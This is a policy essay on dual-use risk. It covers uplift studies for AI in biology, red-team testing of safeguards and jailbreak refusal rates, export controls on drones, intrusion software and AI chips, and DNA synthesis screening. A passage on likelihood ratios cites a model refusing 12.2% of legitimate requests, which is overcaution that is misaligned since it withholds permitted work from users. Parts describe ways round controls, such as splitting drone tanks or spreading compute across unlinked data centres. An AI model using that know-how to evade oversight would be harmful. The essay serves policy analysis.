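An attacker who can already do something gains little from a model that can do it too. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft voluntary guidelines from the US standards agency, therefore focuses on marginal risk, the additional misuse risk that a model introduces. NIST asks developers to compare the model with the tools attackers already have. They should also consider how many attackers there are and which barriers remain, such as limited access to materials. A simple way to write this is:

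Marginal risk = number of attackers × (chance of success with the model − chance without it) × harm of a success

If 10 attackers each have a 2% chance of success using a search engine and a 5% chance using the model, the model adds 0.3 successful attacks on average. If an open-weight model already gives them a 5% chance, the new model adds none. This calculation leaves out people who attempt an attack only because the model exists, and attacks that become more harmful with its help, so a full assessment has to estimate those separately.

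*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by Carter Musheno of the Washington think tank CSIS, calls a similar idea the "distance to harm". Musheno imagines a gate, the point at which a particular harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor, and a ladder whose rungs are the things that help the actor reach it, such as money, expertise, materials and access. AI can add missing rungs. A model that explains uranium enrichment does little for a novice with no centrifuges, but it might help a state that already has a civilian nuclear industry. Musheno therefore wants evaluators to specify the outcome and the actor, identify the bottleneck that the model eases, and report which physical obstacles remain and whether the capability also helps defenders.

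Researchers call a measured improvement of this kind uplift. It is easy to confuse with the likelihood ratio because people often express both as multiples. Uplift compares people who have the model with similar people who don't, while the likelihood ratio compares harmful users with harmless ones. A model that makes novices four times as good at biology does so for students and attackers alike. This makes an attack more likely to succeed, but it doesn't make any given user more likely to be an attacker.

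In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave some novices access to large language models (LLMs), the technology behind AI chatbots, and others only the internet. On computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores.

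Laboratory work produced a much less dramatic result. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either LLMs and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76). The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory, without instruction, on tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The LLMs came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and had no safety classifiers switched on. Success required growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with LLMs (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three tasks.

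More of the group with LLMs succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), and more of them completed 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

This does not show that LLMs gave no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without LLMs and 40.4% with them. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Its results are compatible with LLMs cutting the success rate to a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical one, again with a wide margin of error. Even so, the trial provides far more evidence than anyone had before. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN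 Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares uplift studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, lists earlier laboratory trials with eight and ten participants.

The trial also tested only novices, and only some of the steps an attacker would have to complete. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants skipped the step at which a DNA supplier might refuse an attacker's order. A result for novices is also little evidence of what experts could do with AI. CSIS describes a team of researchers who used AI models to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, had nearly 300 of them synthesised, and obtained 16 working viruses.

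As AI models spread, the internet alone becomes a less realistic baseline. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by the AI company Reflection, in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus that could be used as a weapon. The trial compared help from Beam with help from the existing model Kimi K3. The scoring guide listed 14 elements that a workable plan should contain, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The result was not statistically significant.

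Comparing a new model with an existing one fits NIST's definition of marginal risk, but it can hide a gradual increase in risk. If five successive models each give attackers 20% more help than the last, the help grows to about 2.5 times its original level, although no single release looks alarming. Developers could avoid this by comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without LLMs, as well as with the latest competitor.

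### Whether safety is a property of a model

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety depends largely on the setting in which people use a model, and that the model usually can't observe that setting. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, where somebody can see more of the context. NIST similarly attributes the risk of misuse partly to attackers' motives and resources and to society's defences. The likelihood ratio supports the same argument, because if a marketer and a phisher ask for the same email, no test of the model will distinguish them.

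Some capabilities are dangerous enough to restrict regardless of how most people would use them. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 is an attacker, and the model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point. Each additional user then adds, on average, one ten-millionth of the harm of a successful attack. For a fraud that costs $100,000, this comes to one cent, and almost any restriction would cost honest users more. For a pandemic that costs $1 trillion, it comes to $100,000, which is more than most people would gain from the capability. The developer knows equally little about the user's intentions in both cases, and only the size of the harm differs.

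Critics of restrictions can dispute the one percentage point, since the true increase may be close to zero if attackers can get the same help elsewhere or if a DNA supplier would stop them anyway. The laboratory trial partly supports this objection for mid-2025 models. But in the pandemic example, an increase of one hundredth of a percentage point would still cost $1,000 per user, and no trial with a few hundred participants could rule out an effect that small. Uplift studies therefore can't settle the argument for the worst harms, and restricting access before the evidence is complete is reasonable. For fraud and most other everyday misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case.

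A restriction based on capability also depends on the developer keeping control of the model. Barnett and Thiergart point out that evaluators can judge misuse risk only if they are better than attackers at drawing out what a model can do, and this advantage largely disappears if somebody publishes or steals the model's parameters. Even a secure developer has to give some people access to restricted capabilities, as OpenAI does when it gives approved security users a version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer refusals. The developer can't use the model's test scores to decide whom to approve.

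### Testing the safeguard

When harmful and harmless use differ only in the last step, the most useful evaluation tests the control on that step. NIST recommends a red team, a group that plays the attacker, with a clear goal, a realistic setting, and at least as much information about the system as a real attacker would have. It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards, and as part of a complete product. Comparing these results shows how much protection the safeguards add. Zero Energy could not show this because the institute had switched the safeguards off.

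Developers already run some tests of safeguards. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt against Astra had the same independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried 20 times would succeed at least once about five times in six. The test covers what the model refuses to discuss, so it does not show whether anything would stop an exploit from reaching a stranger's server.

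The likelihood ratio depends on how often a model refuses legitimate requests as well as how often it refuses harmful ones. If a model refused 91.5% of harmful requests and 12.2% of legitimate ones, the rate that Campbell and colleagues found, the ratio would be 7.5. A refusal would then raise the probability that a request was harmful from 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 13,000. A control that blocked the same share of attacks but only one in a thousand legitimate actions would have a ratio of 915.

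A test at the last step should therefore include matched pairs of harmful and harmless actions. Evaluators could command the drone to make one release over a car park and another just inside the edge of a registered field. They could give the AI agent one server that the client owns and one that the client doesn't, both on an isolated network. Red teams already send disguised sequences to DNA suppliers, and they could add unusual but legitimate orders to measure false alarms.

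A rough statistical rule is that if a control makes no mistakes in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3 ÷ n. Showing that it blocks fewer than one harmless action in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 harmless trials without a false alarm. If 60 attacks all fail, the share that gets through is probably below 5%, but only for attacks like those the red team tried. A drone's release lock might withstand 60 forged locations and still fail when someone unscrews it, so evaluators need to let the red team try physical tampering too.

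## Whether export rules can separate the uses

An export control requires exporters to get a government licence before certain goods, software or technical knowledge leave the country. The government can refuse the licence if it expects the buyer to do harm. Governments decide which sales need a licence in two main ways.

A list control applies to items that meet listed specifications. The exporter compares its product with the list, and a customs officer can check the result against a data sheet. An end-use control depends instead on what the buyer will do with the item. Under US rules, an exporter who knows that a customer will use a fermenter to make biological weapons needs a licence even if the fermenter is too small to be on the list.

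An export control list can't separate two uses of one item, because it defines the item by specifications that are the same for both uses. Lists still help keep a class of equipment out of countries where harmful use is common. But the useful evidence there is the destination, which doesn't distinguish between two buyers in the same country.

An end-use control relies on a fact that does differ between the two buyers, provided the exporter knows it.

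### What an exporter can be expected to know

Under the US Export Administration Regulations, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that something is true or will happen, and a court can infer that awareness if an exporter deliberately avoided the facts. Official guidance lists red flags, such as a customer who turns down routine installation or whose business has no obvious need for the product. An exporter who sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. If there are no red flags and no specific rule requires more, the exporter can generally accept what the customer says.

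A high probability of harmful use is hard to establish when harmful buyers are rare. If 1 drone buyer in 100,000 is an attacker, the exporter needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 100,000 before harmful use becomes as likely as not. A signed promise to use the drone for farming is far weaker evidence. If 99% of honest buyers and 95% of attackers sign it, a signature has a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and barely changes the probability that the buyer is an attacker.

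The standard is easier to meet when the suspicious group is small. Suppose 1 in 20 buyers ordering through a trading company diverts the goods, and an unexplained change of delivery address is 50 times as common among those buyers as among the rest. Such a change raises the probability of diversion from 5% to about 72%. End-use controls therefore work best when the government has already identified a suspicious group of buyers, through intelligence or earlier cases, and has told exporters who they are.

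Sellers also have a reason not to investigate buyers closely, because detailed questions may reveal something that loses them the sale. A rule against deliberate ignorance is hard to enforce against a company that simply didn't think to ask. Even a diligent exporter knows only what is true on the day of the sale. A buyer can change the use a year later, when the exporter may no longer have any contact with them, and the change may go unnoticed unless someone checks after shipment.

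### Drones under the missile regime

Seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to slow the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. The regime is informal, and each of its 35 current members applies a common control list through its own licensing system. The strictest part of the list, Category I, includes any complete rocket or unmanned aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms, roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, for at least 300 kilometres. Members agreed to a strong presumption of denial for these exports, regardless of the buyer's purpose. Drones that can fly 300 kilometres but can't carry 500 kilograms that far fall into Category II, where governments decide case by case.

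These thresholds sort aircraft by size, which is a poor guide to how their owners use them. The original Predator could fire missiles but carried only about 200 kilograms, so it was below the Category I threshold. The Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance drone, carries more than a tonne and was above it.

The regime's definition of range makes it hard for a manufacturer to design around the threshold. Range means the maximum one-way distance with full tanks and the most efficient flight profile, and the assessor has to consider whether the operator could trade fuel for payload. A drone sold as able to carry 400 kilograms for 1,000 kilometres might therefore be in Category I, because with less fuel it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The definition also excludes external limits on range, such as operating restrictions or the reach of a data link. This is prudent, since a buyer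 could remove a restriction after delivery, but it also means a manufacturer can't get its drone into a lower category by adding a geofence, even an effective one.

One Category II entry comes much closer to the last step. It covers any drone that can fly autonomously or beyond the operator's sight and has, or was designed for, an aerosol dispenser holding more than 20 litres. The entry applies whatever the drone's range, because a small aircraft could spread a chemical or biological agent. A note to the list gives pesticides for crop dusting as an example of an aerosol, so the drafters knew the entry would cover farm equipment. Agricultural drones with 40-litre tanks are now common.

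The entry gives a government a useful chance to examine the buyer, but it doesn't show what the buyer will put in the tank. The volume limit is also easy to stay under, because two drones with 20-litre tanks can spray as much as one with a 40-litre tank, and the entry covers neither of the smaller drones.

Much of the harm from drones now comes from models that fall below the thresholds. Soldiers in Ukraine have dropped grenades from camera drones that weigh about a kilogram and that anyone could buy in a shop. A control list that included those drones would affect a very large number of photographers, surveyors and hobbyists.

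At the upper end, the United States has changed how it applies the thresholds without changing the numbers. It had proposed that the regime treat slower drones more leniently, but the regime works by consensus and the other members did not agree. In July 2020 the US government announced that it would treat Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II. This includes the Reaper, a successor to the Predator, which can carry well over 500 kilograms but flies much slower than that. In September 2025 the State Department went further and said it would review exports of large military drones much as it does those of crewed military aircraft.

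American manufacturers had complained for years that China, which is not a member of the regime, was selling armed drones to customers the United States had turned down. That is a reasonable argument against a strict rule, since a refusal prevents little if the buyer can get a similar aircraft elsewhere. The speed test also makes some technical sense, because most cruise missiles fly faster than 800 kilometres an hour and most propeller-driven drones don't. But it can't separate a drone's uses, since the same Reaper can fly a surveillance mission or bomb a village. Since the reinterpretation, US export decisions have depended less on the control list and more on case-by-case licensing judgements about the buyer.

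### Intrusion software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 states that coordinate their export control lists for conventional weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 it added entries connected with "intrusion software". Journalists and researchers had found that companies such as Hacking Team and Gamma, which made FinFisher, were selling surveillance tools to governments that used them against dissidents.

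The arrangement defines intrusion software as software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, or to defeat a device's protective measures. The software must also either extract or change data, or alter the normal path of a program so that the program runs instructions from outside. The arrangement listed the systems and programs specially designed to generate, operate or deliver intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. The drafters wanted to control the supplier's command centre without treating every infected laptop that crossed a border as an illegal export.

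Security researchers objected that the definition described their ordinary work. To show that a flaw is real, a tester often has to write code that gets past a protective measure and makes a program run instructions supplied from outside. A tool for testing defences can therefore fit the definition as fully as a spy's tool does. The entry on technology caused even more trouble, because a researcher who found a flaw in a foreign product might need an export licence before explaining it to the manufacturer, and attackers could keep using the flaw while the application was pending.

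The United States proposed its own version in May 2015. It would have required a licence for every destination except Canada, with a policy of presumptive denial for products that included or supported exploits for unknown flaws. Google told the government that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers discuss flaws with colleagues and outside researchers around the world. Because of the legal uncertainty, Hewlett-Packard withdrew later that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where researchers win prizes for demonstrating flaws that manufacturers then fix. The US government dropped its proposal and went back to renegotiate with the other members.

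In December 2017 the members narrowed the entries. The controls on technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure (reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them) or to the exchange of information needed to respond to an attack. The members also exempted software designed only to deliver updates, if the owner or operator of the system receiving them has authorised its operation. The original entries had described what software could do. The changes added criteria based on who receives the information and whether the owner has agreed, which differ between defenders and attackers.

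The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers controls on dual-use exports, adopted the entries in October 2021 and created an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports. The exception lets companies send listed tools to most countries without a licence. Tighter conditions apply to government customers in countries of concern, and another set applies to private customers in some of those countries. The exception doesn't apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer system without authorisation from its owner, operator or administrator.

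The owner's consent is almost exactly what separates a security test from a break-in. But the regulation requires the seller to know whether the owner has consented, and the customer may not choose a target until months after the sale. A company that sells a copy of a testing tool will rarely see the target list. A company that runs the tool as a service on its own computers can see every address, and could ask for the owner's consent before each test. The regulation is therefore much stronger for a hosted service than for a download.

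The history of commercial spyware gives mixed evidence about what these licences achieve. Listing the product helped in Italy, which in 2016 withdrew Hacking Team's general permission to export and required it to apply for individual licences, so officials could consider each customer. Israel's defence ministry also licensed exports of Pegasus, the phone spyware made by NSO Group, but investigators later found it on the phones of journalists and activists. The approved customers were government agencies, and a licence that named the agency did not determine whether it would use Pegasus on a terrorist's phone or a reporter's.

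AI agents weaken the list further. Its entries cover products specially designed or modified for intrusion, which probably excludes a general-purpose model that also writes letters and corrects spreadsheets. Yet one such model, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-built simulated network in every run. Extending the entries to every model with that ability would put general office tools on the list and repeat the mistake of 2013 on a much larger scale.

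### The chip rule of November 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justified the restrictions by what the chips could help to produce, including weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and surveillance technology. The chips themselves are on a list, and the main specification is total processing performance (TPP):

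TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The TPP formula includes a 2 because a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Manufacturers usually count both already, so TPP is their advertised figure multiplied by the number of bits. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, excluding the speedup from skipping zeros, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

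For years the restrictions did not cover renting chips, so a Chinese company could use a data centre in another country over the internet. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS advised in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014. The list controlled the chips themselves, but the harm the government feared came from calculations that someone could run on them from abroad.

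The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. ("Super Intelligence" is the term that US rules now use for AI, under an executive order.) The rule requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that there are more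 than 20 such countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea.

BIS calls this an end-use control, which is accurate for the data centre, since the rule depends on what the data centre will do with its chips. But the rule separates the customers renting those chips by where their parent company has its headquarters, so it treats a Chinese hospital training a model to read X-rays the same as a Chinese weapons laboratory. An exporter can often find the headquarters in a company register, but can learn little from it about how a particular customer will use the chips. The government can still consider the use, because it reviews applications case by case.

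"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The number of chips this represents depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP of one chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | About 15,800 | About 760 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | About 575 |
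| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | About 335 |

If 760 H100s ran for 90 days at 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is roughly seven times the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but far less than developers now use for their largest models. The threshold therefore covers much more than the training of leading models, but a small company can still rent a few dozen chips without reaching it.

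Like the "types and quantities" condition in the Chemical Weapons Convention, a threshold of this kind works when the harmful use requires larger quantities than ordinary use does. That is a sensible assumption for training a large model but a bad one for hacking with an existing model. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour, 760 H100s would cost about $1,520 an hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median break-in on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest range cost $168, which would pay for less than seven minutes of that cluster. A group with a capable model could run many such attacks without coming near the threshold.

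The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities connected to share resources, balance workloads and copy data. Including linked centres prevents a company from splitting one large training run between two nearby buildings. Running thousands of separate copies of a finished model needs much less connection between sites, so a customer could perhaps spread that work over several unlinked data centres and stay below the threshold at each. The limit will therefore probably restrict the training of models more effectively than their use, although the rule is meant to address both.

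### When the use changes later

An ordinary end-use control depends on what the exporter knows at the time of the sale, but the November rule also covers what happens afterwards. Suppose a data centre in Japan buys 2,000 H100s for local customers, and two years later it agrees to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. Those 1,000 chips have a combined TPP of about 15.8 million, so the agreement needs a licence, even though the original sale did not. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original purchase.

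The rule corrects one of the main weaknesses of end-use controls by moving the duty from the manufacturer, which has probably lost track of the chips, to the data centre, which bills the customer every month. The data centre knows how many chips it has rented out and the name on the account, but it may not know who owns the company behind that name. Although the rule requires "robust due diligence" on direct and indirect ownership, a customer that wants to hide its parent company can rent through a reseller or set up a new firm with a local director.

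Data centres that already provided this much computing to the companies concerned have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The threat is credible for a business that needs new chips every year or two, but weaker against a data centre that has bought all the chips it wants and is beyond the reach of US courts.

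BIS also added a control that doesn't depend on anyone's knowledge of the customer. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because the government considers chips sent there more likely to be diverted to someone other than the declared buyer. Companies with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. The destination is easy to check and may be evidence of diversion, but the likelihood ratio is probably modest, and the licence requirement also burdens honest buyers in those five countries. The rule includes a warning that Washington may punish countries that tolerate evasion, for example with import restrictions, which gives their governments a reason to investigate customers whom a US exporter could never visit.

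### The exemption for recommender systems

The November rule does make one distinction based on what the chips compute. The licence requirement for data centres doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS explains that these functions "do not pose the same national security threat".

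Regulators could not make this distinction by the number of chips alone, because a large shopping or video platform may need thousands for its recommendations. The same chips also train language models, and some companies do both. ByteDance, for example, runs recommendation systems for its video apps and trains the Doubao language models. Anyone checking the exemption would have to establish that the software is a recommender, that its purpose is commercial, and that the customer doesn't secretly use the same chips for something else.

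A data centre's operator can measure how much power the chips draw, how much memory a job uses, how long it runs and how the chips exchange data. Traditional recommenders spend much of their time looking up entries in huge tables that describe users and products, which produces a different pattern from training a language model. The difference has become less reliable as companies build recommenders from transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. Inspecting the code and data would settle more cases, but a shopping company would have to reveal its customers' behaviour and its most valuable software, which puts the exemption in what Vaynman and Volpe call the dead zone.

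A less intrusive check would have an inspector examine randomly chosen chips at random times. Suppose a Chinese company rents 5,000 H100s and says that all of them run recommendations. It would need to divert only 760, or about 15%, to reach the threshold for other uses. If the inspector recognises a diverted job half the time, each check has a 7.6% chance of exposing the diversion, and the inspector needs 38 checks for a 95% chance of finding it at least once. If the inspector also mistakes 1% of genuine recommendation jobs for something else, an honest customer has about a 32% chance of at least one false alarm in those 38 checks.

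Those figures are encouraging, because a second look could resolve most false alarms and 38 checks is not many. But they depend on the inspector choosing when to check. A customer with an hour's warning could pause the other work and restart it afterwards. The data centre is best placed to make the checks, but it earns money from the customer and would lose business by finding a violation. It would be more reliable if the operator installed the recommender on a separate cluster and controlled what other software could run there, so that the customer could not change the use without the operator's help.

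Even if the software could be checked perfectly, someone would still have to decide what counts as "commercial." BIS includes "weaponized disinformation" among the threats that justify the rule, and a recommender, which determines what posts millions of people see, can promote a government's propaganda as well as shoes. The operator might see the difference in the weights given to particular accounts or subjects, but measurements of power or memory wouldn't show it. BIS may be right that training advanced models is the greater danger, but the exemption treats all recommendation as harmless, when its effects depend on what the owner chooses to promote.

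### Direct sales to China

Ten months before the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on selling some chips directly to China. It replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, limits just high enough to include Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exporters still need a licence and must meet several conditions to qualify for case-by-case review.

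Some of these conditions concern supply. The chips must be on sale in the United States, exports must not delay American orders, and total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of the number shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample of each shipment to confirm its performance. The test helps protect against sellers mislabeling faster chips, but it can't determine how a buyer intends to use them.

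Other conditions concern the people who will use the chips. The applicant has to list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or one of five other places, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them. The company receiving the chips has to check its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application has to describe how. These conditions cover facts that could differ between harmful and harmless use, but they leave most of the checking to a company in China, where an American official may find it hard to verify the information.

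If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s to American customers, the cap would allow up to 200,000 for China and Macau, subject to licences. Those chips would provide more than 260 times the computing power set as the November threshold for the rule on remote access. BIS expected the new policy to add only about 100 applications a year, so officials should have time to examine each one closely, but a single approval could cover a large number of chips.

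The two rules also treat similar access differently. Under the January policy, a Chinese company that wants H200s for a data centre in China can get case-by-case review. If it wants to put them in its own data centre in another country, such as Norway, the presumption of denial still applies. If it rents the same number from a Norwegian firm, the November rule again allows case-by-case review. The chips could do the same calculations in all three data centres. There may be good trade and strategic reasons for these differences, such as helping American firms keep their Chinese customers, but they don't help to identify a harmful use.

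### Controls on the models themselves

The November rule also removed a control on model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had created the control in January 2025, as a list entry in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The entry applied to closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights, if they were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. That much training would take the cluster of 760 H100s more than ten years. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and the November rule formally deleted most of it.

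The withdrawn export-control entry for model weights would have done little to separate uses. It would have treated a foreign bank and a foreign intelligence agency alike if both wanted the same model, and it did not cover open-weight models. End-use controls, such as those on helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, still apply. The stronger argument for keeping the entry was that nobody can recall copied weights, whereas a data centre can cut off a customer who turns out to be dangerous. For weights, requiring a licence before the transfer is therefore more useful than learning about the use afterwards, even if the licensing office can only guess what the use will be.

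China has proposed nearly the opposite approach. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) that the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not using one through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) that companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

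The United States now regulates remote access to chips and has dropped the entry for models from its export control list, while China's draft rules would regulate the export of models but exempt remote access to them. China's choice makes some sense as a way of preventing misuse, because a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can see what users ask for and refuse them. But the exemption doesn't require the developer to monitor use. A foreign criminal who used a Chinese model through a programming interface would need no export licence, and whether anyone stopped him would depend on the developer's own checks.

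## Controlling the last step in biology: DNA orders and synthesizers

A protein design can't hurt anyone until someone makes the protein, usually from DNA that encodes it. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* therefore calls DNA synthesis a "key choke point". Checking the DNA still works when an attacker avoids a well-guarded model and uses an open-weight one.

Many laboratories buy DNA from specialist suppliers. The customer sends a sequence of nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, and the supplier makes the molecule and ships it. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the concern about such orders to 2002, when three scientists in New York State built an infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, with no live virus to start from. In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* bought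 a 78-nucleotide piece of the smallpox genome, which is about 185,000 nucleotides long, and found that many suppliers didn't always check their orders. Five suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common way to screen sequences and customers.

### What happens to an order

Suppose a university laboratory is developing a vaccine and orders a gene found in a dangerous virus. A careful supplier first checks the customer. It searches for the customer's name on sanctions lists and other watchlists, confirms that the laboratory exists and that the customer works there, and asks what the DNA is for.

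Software then compares the order with known sequences of concern, which help a pathogen cause disease or make a toxin harmful. The usual "best match" method searches a large database for the known sequence most similar to the order, and flags the order if that sequence is one of concern. This method would correctly flag the vaccine laboratory's gene.

A flagged order goes to a human reviewer, who first decides whether the matched sequence is dangerous. *Beyond sequence similarity* notes that the software also flags harmless sequences from regulated organisms. If the sequence is dangerous, the reviewer looks for evidence that the customer has a legitimate need for it, such as earlier publications, a research grant or a biosafety approval. The reviewer can then ship the order, refuse it or ask for more documents.

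If the order still looks suspicious, the supplier reports it, because a customer who is refused but not reported can try another supplier. US guidance gives examples of when to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. But Epstein and colleagues point out that suppliers find reporting difficult, because customers trust them with valuable designs. Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order, the customer and the checks, which investigators can search if something goes wrong.

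Most of the expense of screening DNA orders comes from checking customers. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of £0.10 per gene-length order for comparing the sequence and £0.95 for checking that the customer is legitimate. For an order the software has flagged, the estimates are £0.53 for the sequence comparison and £73 for the customer check.

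Suppliers have tried to avoid this cost before. In 2009 two of the largest, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed automatically comparing orders with a preselected, continually updated list of concerning sequences, without human analysis. This would have been faster and cheaper, but critics said it was less effective than what many companies already did, and the two companies dropped the proposal within months.

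### The US policy of November 2026

For years US screening rules were voluntary. A 2024 framework tied them to federal research funding, but it relied largely on suppliers to vouch for themselves, and a presidential order in May 2025 called for a replacement. The White House issued one on 5 November 2026, more than a year late. It is the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, or NSTM-6. ("Nucleic acid" covers both DNA and RNA.)

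The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, describes the US DNA screening policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy applies to anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research, directly or through another recipient. These recipients may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified companies, called "Adherent Suppliers".

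To qualify, a supplier must run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through a NIST-verified screener. Official guidance from 2010 set the minimum at 200. A lower minimum catches more dangerous orders but makes review harder, because a short sequence is less likely to be unique to a dangerous organism.

The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Guidance from 2023 asked for three years, or up to eight if possible. The screener will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so reporting no longer depends entirely on a supplier's willingness to lose a customer.

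NIST will write the standards and maintain the official list of sequences of concern. It will also send red teams to test screeners and suppliers.

Benchtop synthesizers need a separate rule because they make DNA in the user's laboratory, where no supplier can refuse the order. *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes earlier guidance that recommended screening on these machines. The 2024 framework covered their sale. NSTM-6 goes further by requiring the machine to block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

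This is an actuator-level control, but the synthesizer's owner has physical access to the lock, like the owner of a drone with a locked release. NIST's tests will therefore need to cover physical tampering as well as the software's ability to recognise a sequence.

A grant recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years. Compliance also affects payment decisions under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. One researcher's violation can count against a whole institution, so a university has a strong reason to control what its laboratories buy. The government is phasing in the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027.

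### Gaps in the policy

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) estimates that the federal government funds 75% of US life sciences research. This share of legitimate research doesn't measure how well the policy covers attackers, who don't need federal grants. The policy reaches a privately funded attacker only if the supplier applies the same checks to all its customers.

NTI says nothing requires a supplier with both federally funded and other customers to screen every order. The policy refers to implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders" but includes no way to enforce it. A company that sells mainly to universities will probably screen everyone anyway, since the software is cheap and separating the orders takes work. Suppliers with no federally funded customers have much less reason to pay for reviewers, and can undercut competitors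 who do.

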